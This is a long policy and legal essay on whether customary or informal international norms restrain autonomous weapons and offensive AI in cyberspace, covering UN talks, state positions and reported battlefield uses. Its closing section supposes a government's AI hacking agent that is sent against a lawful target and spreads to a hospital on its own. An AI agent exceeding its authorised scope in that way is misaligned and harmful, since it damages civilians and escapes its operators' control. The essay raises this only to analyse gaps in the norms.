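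Bradley and Gulati report that several writers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries thought a country could leave at least some customary rules if it gave notice. The Dutch jurist Bynkershoek believed a country could even abolish ambassadors' immunities by public announcement. The opposite view became dominant in the twentieth century, and Bradley and Gulati find it plausible that Western lawyers adopted it to stop new, non-Western states from rejecting rules that a few Western powers had made. When dozens of colonies became independent in the 1950s and 1960s, many objected to being held to such rules. Governments never settled the general question and dealt with particular disputes through treaties.

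Estreicher replies that Bradley and Gulati rely on what writers said and offer no evidence that states withdrew from settled rules. He also doubts that states would use a right to withdraw, because a government that announces its withdrawal admits that the rule exists, and it would rather argue that it doesn't. The United States did this in 2006, when it told the Red Cross that a rule on the Red Cross's list of customary law had not become custom at all, rather than claiming only to be a persistent objector to it.

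Weapons are also a difficult case for the right to withdraw, as Bradley and Gulati acknowledge. Suppose custom required every country to destroy its biological weapons, and one country waited until the others had done so and then withdrew. The others would expect this and keep their weapons. Bradley and Gulati accept that cooperation may then depend on restricting withdrawal. But they doubt that custom can manage such cases, and they note that states usually use treaties for arms control. The danger would be smaller if the others could rearm quickly, as they might with autonomous drones, but a country could still be attacked before it had rearmed.

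The legal scholar Andrew Guzman has made the narrower proposal that a state may object once a rule starts to affect it significantly. This seems fairer to a state that had no reason to follow the debate earlier. But it would largely defeat a rule against autonomous weapons, because such a rule starts to matter to a state when it can build them, and the state could opt out at that moment.

### What happens when restraint costs some states more

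Fon and Parisi use a mathematical model to show how the timing of objections shapes a rule. Their example is a duty to rescue foreign ships, but the model also fits a duty to restrain one's own weapons. Let *e* be the strictness of the rule, α the chance that a state benefits from other states' compliance in a given period, and β the chance that it has to comply itself. The state gains *be* when it benefits from others' compliance and loses *ae*² when it has to comply, so its loss grows at an increasing rate as the rule gets stricter. Its expected net gain in each period is α*be* − β*ae*², which is highest when *e* = α*b*/(2β*a*). A state that expects to benefit often and comply rarely therefore wants a strict rule.

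Suppose *b* is 20 and *a* is 1. A state for which α and β are equal wants a strictness of 10. A strong military power that expects to use autonomous weapons far more often than it faces them might have an α only 0.4 times its β, and would want a strictness of 4. If it objects in time, the rule binds it only to a strictness of 4, and other states owe it no more than that in return. It may reject the rule altogether if it would do better protecting itself.

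If the strong power misses its chance and the rule settles at 10, it can lower its obligation only towards states that agree. A state that still wants 10 can insist on 10, and one whose preference has fallen to 7 will agree to 7 but no lower. So states that lose a lot through restraint have the most control while a rule is forming, but that control passes to states that lose little once the rule has settled.

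A country that does not yet have autonomous weapons has nothing to give up and may fear other countries' weapons, so it wants a strict rule and has no reason to object while the rule is forming. Its preference changes when it acquires the weapons. If the rule has matured by then, customary law would still bind the country to it.

The model shows what a state would be obliged to do but doesn't predict whether it would comply. Fon and Parisi also conclude that treaties may work better than custom when states differ a lot, because states can bargain over a treaty and compensate those that lose by it. A country that gives up an effective weapon might want help with its defence in return, which custom can't provide.

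### What a state arming in 2035 would inherit

The ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people probably has the best chance of becoming custom. Few governments openly say they use such weapons, but that isn't yet a general practice of restraint, because many governments have none to use. The United Nations commission also disregards conduct that other states don't know about, so secret restraint doesn't help establish the rule, and secret use wouldn't count against it until it was discovered. The manufacturer's denial of the alleged Kargu-2 attack in Libya adds little, because a company's statements are not state practice.

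The evidence of a legal duty is even weaker. The American rules on autonomy are only national policy, and Türkiye's refusal to treat the expert group's text as settled custom is direct evidence against a duty. A government can cancel the legal effect of its good behaviour by saying that no rule requires it.

Several military powers also oppose new binding rules, Russia most openly. A lone objector might win an exemption from a rule that binds everyone else, but if many specially affected states object, the rule doesn't form for anybody. When the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in 1996, Judge Stephen Schwebel wrote that reliance on them was the practice of five major powers and their allies, and so could not be dismissed as the behaviour of a lone objector.

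At the end of 2026 there is therefore probably no customary rule specifically against autonomous weapons that target people. State practice suggests that weapons that target radars are allowed, since armies openly own the Harpy and similar munitions. If nothing changed by 2035, a newly armed state would be bound by the general laws of war and any treaties it had joined. It would have to aim only at military targets, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions, but it could let a machine choose between lawful targets. Its own conduct would also affect whether a stricter rule formed.

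If a rule had formed by 2032, say, it would bind a state that armed later from the day it armed, even if that state had never spoken in the debate. A government that wants to keep its options open should therefore object now, while it has no weapons to defend. It only has to state its objection clearly to other governments and repeat it when necessary. A campaign that publicizes an emerging legal rule could prompt cautious governments to object, and enough objections would stop the rule from forming.

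The newcomer could still deny that the rule existed, or say that its drone attacks vehicles and only happens to kill the people inside. The World Court could not decide the point unless both states had accepted its authority. A legal rule would still help weaker states because, as Estreicher observes, custom lets them register an objection without using force.

### Does public conscience already forbid these weapons?

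Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that fully autonomous weapons would violate the Martens Clause, which states accepted long ago. Where no treaty applies, the clause leaves people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed it in 1899, breaking a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies. Versions of it appear in the 1949 Geneva Conventions and in the preamble of the CCW. If the argument is right, a state that acquires fully autonomous weapons in 2035 can't complain that others made the rule without it, because nearly every state has accepted a treaty containing the clause.

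Human Rights Watch says that the principles of humanity require compassion, judgement and respect for human dignity. It argues that a machine can't feel compassion or understand what a death means, so letting it decide to kill treats a person as an object. As evidence of public conscience, it cites a 2013 survey in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed the trend towards autonomous weapons, as did 73 per cent of respondents on active military duty. By July 2018, 26 states supported a ban and more than 100 had called for some kind of binding instrument.

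Lawyers disagree about what the clause does. Some think it only reminds states that custom still applies when a treaty is silent. Estreicher reads it in much this way, as an assurance to treaty drafters that custom will cover whatever they leave out. Others treat humanity and public conscience as independent standards that can make a weapon unlawful. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position and used them to interpret unclear rules. Only the second reading would ban autonomous weapons without further law. Human Rights Watch objects that the first reading makes most of the clause redundant, since the clause mentions humanity and conscience separately from custom. That is a reasonable point about the wording, but it supports Cassese's reading as much as the second.

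How states have used the clause also counts against the second reading. When critics of blinding lasers appealed to humanity and public conscience in the 1990s, governments responded by writing a new protocol. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective response to new military technology, but still could not say that using nuclear weapons was always unlawful. The court would therefore be unlikely to find that the clause alone prohibits a drone.

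The evidence of public conscience is also thin. A 55 per cent majority in one country hardly establishes a dictate of public conscience, and Human Rights Watch warns that a poll's wording can influence the answers. It also treats widespread support for human control as support for a ban, although governments mean very different things by control. Human Rights Watch itself asks states for a new treaty to remove doubts about the law. The clause gives states a good reason to make a rule, but it is doubtful that the clause already provides that rule.

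### How rules reach companies and armed groups

Companies and armed groups can't make customary law. The United Nations commission says that their conduct matters only indirectly, when states endorse it or react to it. If every large AI developer promised not to build autonomous weapons, the promise would not become customary law, even if they all kept it. It could contribute to a customary rule if governments began to impose the same restraint and said that international law required it.

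International rules mostly apply to companies through national law. The landmine treaty, for example, obliges its members to prevent and punish forbidden activities by people under their jurisdiction. Governments can also refuse export licences or write conditions into military contracts. A company founded after a national law is passed can't claim exemption as a latecomer, because the law applies from its first day in business. However, the company may be able to move to a country with weaker rules.

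International criminal law can also apply to the people who run a company. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes because he had sold Iraq chemicals for making mustard gas. Prosecutors could try the same approach with someone who knowingly supplied an autonomous weapon for attacks on civilians. But they would have to show that a war crime took place, and selecting targets by machine is not a crime in itself.

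The laws of war bind armed groups more directly. Article 3 of each Geneva Convention sets minimum duties in civil wars for "each Party to the conflict", including rebels who never signed the conventions. Lawyers disagree about why these duties bind rebels, but a common explanation is that a state accepts a treaty for everyone on its territory, including people who later take up arms against it. A new treaty on autonomous weapons could bind armed groups in the same way if states wrote it to cover civil wars.

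A rebel group has less to gain than an army does from obeying rules on weapons. A soldier captured in a war between states is a prisoner of war, and the enemy can't punish him merely for having fought. Rebels in a civil war have no such protection, so their government can prosecute them for rebellion even if they followed every rule.

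## How close are states to a norm on autonomous weapons?

Diplomats have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons since 2014. Most governments now say they want such rules, and about a hundred want them to be legally binding. Several of the countries that build the most advanced weapons oppose binding rules or avoid committing themselves. Meanwhile, armies are adding more autonomy to their drones.

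### From "discuss" to "develop"

The talks have moved slowly, as CCW members' instructions to their experts show. In 2013 the members called for informal meetings "to discuss the questions" raised by the new technology, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. After three such meetings they set up the formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. In December 2021 they asked the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). Two years later they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", and in November 2026 they asked for the instrument itself. The members did not tell the experts to negotiate a treaty in any of these mandates.

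Developing countries supplied much of the pressure. *Norm-making and the Global South* (Bode, 2019) found that the number of speakers from the Global South at the meetings doubled between 2014 and 2018. By 2019, 28 states supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, nearly all of them developing countries. Pakistan was the first developing country to make statements on the subject, partly because of drone strikes on its territory. In April 2018 the African Group called it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant" to let machines decide who lives or dies.

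Bode argues that scholars too often treat such countries as merely learning norms from the West. If she is right, many states that acquire autonomous weapons in the 2030s will not be complete newcomers. Pakistan, for example, could hardly complain that others had made the rule without it, but it could still change its mind once it had the weapons. Speaking at meetings is also only a rough measure of influence. Some large countries, including Egypt and Indonesia, were outside the convention when Bode wrote.

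In November 2019 the CCW members agreed on eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should check that new weapons are lawful and protect them from hackers and terrorists. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all accepted the principles, which was easy because none of them forbids a particular weapon. Even the strongest, that accountability cannot pass to a machine, concerns who is to blame after an attack and doesn't specify which attacks states should avoid.

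### Declarations outside the convention

Since 2023 governments have also written texts outside the CCW, where any single country can block a text. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023. The United States launched its own political declaration at the summit, a non-binding list of good practices such as testing systems, training their users and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. South Korea and Spain hosted the next two summits.

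| Text | Who accepted it | Who did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 | All members of the CCW | No member |
| Call to action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, India, Israel |
| US political declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states | Russia, China, India |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | Russia, China, India |
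| Summit declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States, China and others |

In a norm cascade, each new text should attract more states than the last. But the text from the latest summit attracted the fewest, and the two largest military powers had both dropped out. China signed in 2023 but not in 2024, and the United States signed in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2026. The texts differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, and a government may have diplomatic reasons for avoiding a particular document. Still, all the texts are mild and non-binding, so the two governments' decision to stop signing them bodes poorly for an informal norm.

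The declarations would not prohibit autonomous weapons even if every state signed them. They describe how a responsible army should introduce AI, and an army could follow them carefully while still using a Harpy drone to find and attack radars.

### Human control of nuclear launch

States have made more progress on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use these weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Architecture Without an Architect?* notes that a red line against AI in nuclear command seems to be gaining support.

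Four of the nine nuclear states have therefore made some version of this promise, and two of them are rivals. They gave up little by making it, since no leader wants to hand the decision to a machine. Russia has made no similar public commitment. North Korea's law on automatic nuclear strikes does not mention AI, but it favors less human control over launches.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could help a government explain that an attack was an accident before the other side responds, but it does not limit any weapon. Britain and Germany had no such channel in 1940, when stray German bombs fell on London.

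### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW members held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. Instead, the members had to decide what the experts should do next, and the main proposals differed widely. The table is based on the conference papers as reported in the Japanese news article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

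| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol, which would bind the states that joined it | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Another proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
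| Final decision | An instrument whose legal nature is left open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The final document requires the experts to write an instrument setting out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put those laws into practice. They must also consider whether the law needs to develop further, and recommend whether members should adopt the result as a binding protocol. They will meet in March and in late August and early September 2027, and report to the members in 2028.

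Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports the conference president, Julien Thöni, as explaining that members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but acknowledged in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* that others could see the glass as half empty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

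Nakamitsu is right that the experts' task is harder and more definite than before. They used to collect elements that an instrument might contain, and now they have two years to write one. But the members have only postponed their dispute, because the expert group also works by consensus. A country that blocked a treaty mandate in November 2026 has its own diplomats in the group, and they can block a recommendation for a treaty in 2028.

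The conference nearly produced even less. 日本時事新聞 reports that members could not agree on an agenda or rules of procedure, and never formally reviewed how the existing convention was working. The final document does not name the countries that objected.

### What the experts had already agreed

The conference also endorsed the elements that the expert group had adopted by consensus on 4 September, which are the closest thing to a shared standard that the CCW has produced. They cover weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, except when the people planning or carrying out the attack decide on the specific target and the time.

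States should use these weapons under a responsible human command and limit the type of target and the area, duration and scale of an operation. They should be able to deactivate the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too much. These measures fit the view that judgement before launch can count as human control.

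The ICRC objected that the group had mostly restated general principles of the laws of war and not agreed on what to prohibit. The final text omits a ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict, although that ban had broad support. It also omits a ban on weapons that target people, the clearest of the prohibitions states might adopt.

This limits what an informal norm based on the elements could do. If a newcomer sent a drone to hunt people across a whole city for a week, other states could say that it had failed to limit the area and duration. But if the drone searched one street for an hour and the attack was otherwise lawful, the newcomer could say that it had followed every measure.

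### Why one count gives 163 states and another about 100

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where all member states discuss disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons that called on the CCW's members to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The ICRC cites this vote when it says 163 states want negotiations.

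Three weeks later, at the Review Conference, the number was much smaller. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count as 98 halfway through the meeting. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, puts it at around 100, and the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the *Guardian*, at more than 100.

These counts measure different things. The First Committee resolution called for negotiations on an "instrument", which can also mean a non-binding document, while the lower counts cover states that want legally binding rules. All 193 UN members can vote in the First Committee, but only 128 countries belong to the CCW. A government can also vote for a resolution without doing anything further, while supporting a treaty mandate in Geneva brings it closer to a binding obligation.

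A still smaller group of states was ready to start negotiations from the experts' existing text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 in August 2026, including 66 CCW members. In September 2025, 42 had declared themselves ready, so support for negotiations had grown quickly even though the summit declarations were losing signatures.

The figure of about 100 better measures support for a binding prohibition, although a state that supports a treaty in general may reject a particular ban. The figure of 163 shows that few governments are willing to oppose rules openly, which matters because an informal norm depends on what governments feel able to defend in public.

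The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The first resolution, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, passed by 152 votes to 4, and the second passed by 166 to 3 in 2024. The majority has hardly changed, but the opposition now includes the United States, which has the world's largest military budget. It voted for the first two resolutions and against the next one, in 2025. Before that, the opposition consisted mainly of Russia and a few smaller states.

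### The case against binding rules, and the replies

In a paper of 4 November 2026, the United States explained why it prefers a non-binding text. It argued that such a text is easier to revise as technology and military practice change, and that governments can follow it without waiting to ratify it. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use it properly, and that nobody has shown that autonomous weapons need new legal limits.

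The argument about revision has some force, since drones have changed a great deal since the talks began. But a treaty can avoid going out of date by forbidding a purpose, as the ban on blinding lasers does. The argument about speed is weaker. The American plan allowed three years to write a first version and five before a report to the next Review Conference, while the seven states wanted a draft treaty within a year. Ratification would take longer, but the American plan was not quick either.

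The claim about civilians is the most serious. A munition that recognises a particular vehicle and aborts if the match is uncertain may kill fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage. This is a good reason not to ban all autonomous weapons, and the ICRC does not propose to. But it doesn't justify unpredictable weapons, because soldiers can't rely on a weapon to spare civilians if they don't know what it will attack. It also doesn't show that a machine should choose which people to kill, since whether a person on foot is a fighter or a civilian often depends on behaviour that a machine can't interpret from camera images.

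Israel has long made a similar case in the talks, arguing that existing law is sufficient and that autonomous weapons may help armies follow it. Israel also makes and exports the Harpy, so it has a commercial as well as a military interest. Existing law applies to every autonomous weapon, but telling states to obey it will not produce a common standard while they disagree about how much human control it requires.

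Russia also says that existing law is enough, and it wants each state to decide how to keep control of its weapons. In October, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) called the CCW expert group "the best forum" for discussing military AI. This preference is not unreasonable, because the CCW includes the main military powers. But Russia can block any decision there, and according to LB.ua it dragged out the November negotiations to stop stricter limits. A state can look cooperative by insisting on one forum, yet avoid accepting a rule by blocking that forum's decisions.

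The seven countries that wanted a protocol replied that states should settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations, not by repeating the same discussion. In negotiations, governments would at least have to say which wording they could accept, but unwilling ones could still refuse to join. In May 2026 the protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties, fewer than the convention itself, although hardly anyone wants to use the weapon.

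### China, India and Ukraine

China's position is less strict than it sounds. In 2018, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Under its 2022 paper, an autonomous weapon is "unacceptable" only if it is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that take it beyond what humans expect.

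Very few armies would want a weapon with all of these features, since it could attack their own troops and nobody could stop it. The Harpy would be acceptable under this definition because it attacks a particular kind of target and can abort an attack. China can therefore support a ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to use. Its abstention in October 2026 did not commit it to either side, and it may eventually accept a narrow prohibition that Russia would reject.

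India was one of four states that voted against the General Assembly's resolution in 2023. It argued that the matter belonged in the CCW and has resisted calls for a binding treaty. It also did not sign the declarations from The Hague or Seoul. But India accepted the guiding principles in 2019 and did not block the November 2026 mandate, so it seems willing to discuss rules where it has a veto. India buys Israeli loitering munitions and has two nuclear-armed neighbours, so it would have a practical reason to resist a rule that Pakistan or China did not follow.

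Ukraine is the most surprising of the three. According to LB.ua, it was among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, even though drones are essential to its war effort. Its reasons are unclear. It may want to stay close to European governments that support rules, and a protocol that did not cover attacks on targets chosen by a person would not restrict most of its drones. Ukraine suspended the landmine treaty during the war, so its support for a new treaty does not guarantee that it would comply in an emergency.

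### What armies have used

Armies have used autonomous weapons against radars for decades, and there is no dispute about how one of them, the Harpy, works. The evidence that machines have selected people to attack is much weaker. Activists quoted by CNA say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. Most individual claims come from people with a reason to exaggerate or deny what a weapon did.

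A UN panel reported that Kargu-2 drones hunted down fighters in Libya in 2020. It said that forces had programmed the drones to attack without a data link to an operator, which would make them autonomous. But the panel did not say how it knew which mode the drones were in, or report that any particular person had died in an autonomous attack. The case shows that an army may have had an autonomous weapon in battle, but it does not establish that the weapon selected and killed anyone on its own.

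In Ukraine, the best-documented kind of autonomy comes at the end of a drone's flight. An operator picks out a vehicle through the drone's camera, and software then tracks the vehicle and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. A person has chosen the specific target, so the expert group's elements would probably not cover most of these attacks.

In 2023 the Ukrainian maker of the Saker Scout said the drone had attacked Russian equipment without an operator, on a small scale. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia's V2U drone could search for and choose its own targets. Neither source is neutral, because the company sells the drone and Ukraine is at war with Russia. Investigators can find cameras and powerful processors in a drone's wreckage, but those parts may also be used to navigate or to follow a target that a person selected. Both armies have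 probably tried full autonomy, but it is much less certain how often they use it.

In Gaza, the main controversy is about software that recommends targets. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using such a system to decide who was a terrorist and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

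Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because people approve the attacks and other weapons carry them out. But if the officers' account is accurate, it shows how a rule that only requires human approval could fail. Testimony from several people inside the army is stronger evidence than a manufacturer's advertising, though outsiders cannot check how common such short reviews were.

Khaama Press reports that Reuters also mentions concern about weapons with autonomous capabilities in Sudan and elsewhere in the Middle East. Both sides in Sudan's civil war use drones heavily, but this is not evidence that the drones choose their own targets.

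### The American directive

The United States is a major arms producer, and the 2023 version of its Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every strike, and the appropriate level of judgment can vary with the weapon and the situation.

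Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces receive it. They check, among other things, that it will work as expected against an adaptive enemy and stay within limits of time and area. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against fast attacks, provided they target only objects. One that selects people as targets would need the full review. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

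The directive is stricter than its critics sometimes suggest, but it is not a ban. Officials could approve a weapon that seeks out and attacks people if they thought its users had enough judgement over its use. Suppliers set separate limits, as the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic showed.

Even so, the directive could influence other armies. US allies often train with American forces and buy American equipment, and a review process is easier to copy than a weapon. A newcomer that copied the directive would test autonomous weapons carefully, but it would also accept that a responsible army may have them.

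### Many supporters, few producers

By the rough one-third measure, support for rules on autonomous weapons passed the tipping point some time ago. About 100 states is half of the UN's membership, and 163 is more than four-fifths. But the norm also needs the support of critical states, and it is far from having that.

The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules. China favours a ban that would affect almost no weapons, and India prefers a forum where it can block decisions. Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2 drone, accepts no new obligations from the experts' text. Of the countries with the most experience of military drones, only Ukraine seems open to a protocol.

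日本時事新聞 explains why this worries a government like Japan's. Japan said in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement, but it wanted "effective rules", not necessarily binding ones. If Japan joined a protocol that China, Russia and North Korea rejected, it would be bound by rules that did not apply to its neighbours' weapons. The same reasoning could keep many other states from joining, and it gets stronger as their neighbours' weapons improve.

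The hundred states could respond by making their own treaty outside the CCW, as the landmine campaigners did. A treaty would give the norm clear wording and might discourage some companies and allies from making the weapons. But the producers could reply that the states making the rule have little to give up.

An informal norm is still possible despite the opposition to binding rules. The United States says it would accept a non-binding text, and every CCW member has now accepted measures such as limits on area and duration. The producers are therefore closer to a norm on how to use autonomous weapons than to one against them. Under such a norm, each army would set its own limits.

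### What a newcomer would copy

Norms can also form through military practice, without anyone proposing them. A country buying its first armed drones in 2030 will probably learn more from the war in Ukraine than from the talks in Geneva. *Architecture Without an Architect?* observes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its defence against Russia. The essay compares this to NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo, which some lawyers called "illegal but legitimate" and which Russia later cited to justify its own actions in Ukraine.

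The comparison suggests how toleration could turn into a permissive standard. Governments may regard Ukraine as a special case, but other countries at war also think they are defending themselves, and they can ask why they may not do what Ukraine was allowed to do. However, governments' silence about Ukraine is weaker evidence of approval than it seems, because a human chose the target in most of the attacks that people describe as autonomous. Governments have rarely had to respond to a proven case of a machine finding and attacking people on its own.

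There is little sign yet of a permissive norm, under which officers or allies would disapprove of an army for keeping people involved. Companies and armies still often defend themselves by pointing to a human operator, as the maker of the Kargu-2 and the Israeli army did. They would not need to if everyone accepted that machines may choose whom to kill. But the Saker Scout's maker presented its drone's independence as an achievement, which suggests that such a claim can attract some governments as customers even though it can embarrass others.

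The use of autonomous weapons is spreading. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars serve as testing grounds and that the results reach other countries. They describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as already exchanging knowledge. In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving states, the most since records began in 1946, so armies have many places to test weapons.

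Armed groups are further behind. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Reports later claimed that people linked to the cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but the attacks had already increased by then. Kempkey and her co-authors conclude that armed groups have so far gained human skill from war zones, not AI. Groups with skilled pilots have less need for autonomy, but software that replaces a pilot would help groups that have none.

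Newcomers are currently most likely to copy the Ukrainian arrangement, in which a person picks a target and the machine finishes the attack. It is cheap, works despite jamming, and almost nobody condemns it. A ban on weapons that select people to attack would still allow this arrangement, so current practice has not yet made such a ban impossible.

The arrangement may not last. Once a drone can recognise and follow a vehicle or a person, its owner can change the software to let it choose among several targets. Armies will be tempted to do so when jamming prevents operators from seeing targets, or when they have more drones than trained pilots. A country that bought the drone for its tracking software would then have to decide whether to let it choose targets, a decision its supplier, and perhaps its enemy, would already have made.

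## Is there a norm against offensive AI in cyberspace?

Since 2015, states have had an informal code that lists things they should not do to other countries' computers, but it does not mention AI. In 2026, some leading AI developers began withholding their models' strongest hacking abilities from the public. Newcomers have already arrived in both cases: countries that had no part in writing the code, and developers that publish their models for anyone to run.

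### Eleven norms from twenty countries

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) lists eleven "voluntary, non-binding norms" that experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Pakistan, agreed on in June 2015. Only a few are prohibitions. States should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public, such as a power grid. They also should not harm another country's computer emergency teams, use their own teams for attacks, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. Most of the others describe things states should do, such as helping a victim who requests it or encouraging people to report software flaws.

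The norm on infrastructure covers only activity that breaks a state's obligations under international law and "intentionally" causes damage or disruption. In peacetime that rules out most sabotage, but in a war an attack on a power station that supplies an army might be lawful and therefore allowed. None of the norms mentions spying. A government could also break into a grid's control system and wait there for years, and as long as the power stayed on, it could argue that it had damaged nothing.

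To close the wartime gap, Pakistan's delegate asked for hospitals, energy and water to be off limits in both peace and war, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

On paper, the eleven norms have the support of every UN member state. Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, recounts that the General Assembly welcomed them without a vote and called on all members to be guided by them. Two UN groups reaffirmed them in 2021. Russia and the United States jointly sponsored a resolution on the subject that year, according to the yearbook of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. All states reaffirmed the norms again in July 2025 and agreed to set up a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in July 2026. But Meyer (2026), in *Global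 Cyber Security*, thinks that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the whole effort.

Kastelic found no state on record as opposing the norms. Cuba and Iran, which had no experts in the 2015 group, questioned whether such a small group could speak for everyone, but they did not claim to be exempt. They asked for additional norms so that countries left out in 2015 could help write them. This is encouraging, because it suggests that some latecomers want to help make a rule more than they want to escape it. But the norms are voluntary, so Cuba and Iran gave up very little by going along with them.

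Russia complains instead that voluntary norms benefit the states with the most advanced capabilities, and it has proposed a binding convention. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association, describes Russia pressing for binding agreements again in July. Canada, Germany, the United States and others reply that the real problem is that states ignore the existing norms. Russia resists binding rules on autonomous weapons, so it evidently has no general preference for treaties. It may also be more comfortable discussing a future convention than its own compliance.

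### The founders' own record

In December 2015, six months after the experts finished their report, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Russia denied the charge. American officials have since accused Chinese state hackers of entering power, water and transport networks in the United States so they could disrupt them in a future crisis. China denies this. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling code in Russia's power grid. President Trump called the story untrue.

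All three countries had experts in the 2015 group. If the American charges are right, the Ukrainian case is a plain breach of the infrastructure norm. The other two cases are less clear, because the intruders reportedly got in but did not switch anything off.

The most recent accusation came in July 2026, when the European Union and Britain said that Russia's security services were using private companies, activists and criminals to attack European targets. A week later, the *EU Statement* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, repeated the charge at the Global Mechanism and called the use of such proxies contrary to the UN norms. The EU imposed sanctions on some of those involved. Estonia, backed by all the other EU members, objected to a Russian security company taking part in the UN talks.

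The norm exists by the test of justification and disapproval. Accusers cite it, and accused governments deny the act instead of defending it. But these denials are weaker evidence of a norm than the American excuses about landmines, because a government that denies a cyberattack never has to explain why the attack was acceptable.

It is hard to tell whether cyber norms have prevented any attacks. Cyberattacks that cause large blackouts in peacetime are still rare, but this could equally be because the norms work, because governments fear retaliation, or because they prefer to steal secrets quietly. Nobody outside a government can count the attacks it decided against.

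### Why the norms restrict effects and not tools

A text from the first UN cyber working group open to every member recorded "broad agreement" that measures on state behaviour should remain "technology-neutral". States repeated the idea in the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), calling technologies "neutral in and of themselves". This approach makes sense because a rule about damage doesn't go out of date when the software changes, and outsiders can usually see that a hospital has lost its computers even if they can't tell which program was responsible.

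States also wanted to keep offensive cyber tools. At UN talks in 2025, they worried about the growing market in commercial hacking software but stressed that it could be used lawfully. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes a dispute in those talks over whether to promote only peaceful uses of digital technology or to acknowledge that cyber conflict happens. The norms therefore limit offensive operations without forbidding them, whether a person or a machine carries them out.

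This scheme easily covers a government that orders an AI agent to cripple a hospital, because the government has intentionally damaged critical infrastructure, just as if it had hired a hacker. The case is harder when a government sends an agent against a lawful target and the agent spreads to a hospital on its own, because the government could truthfully say that nobody intended the damage. The norm on territory has a similar weakness. It covers only what a state "knowingly" allows, and a government will rarely know what a company's agents are doing at a given moment. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* makes the general point that autonomy strains norms written for "human-directed conduct".

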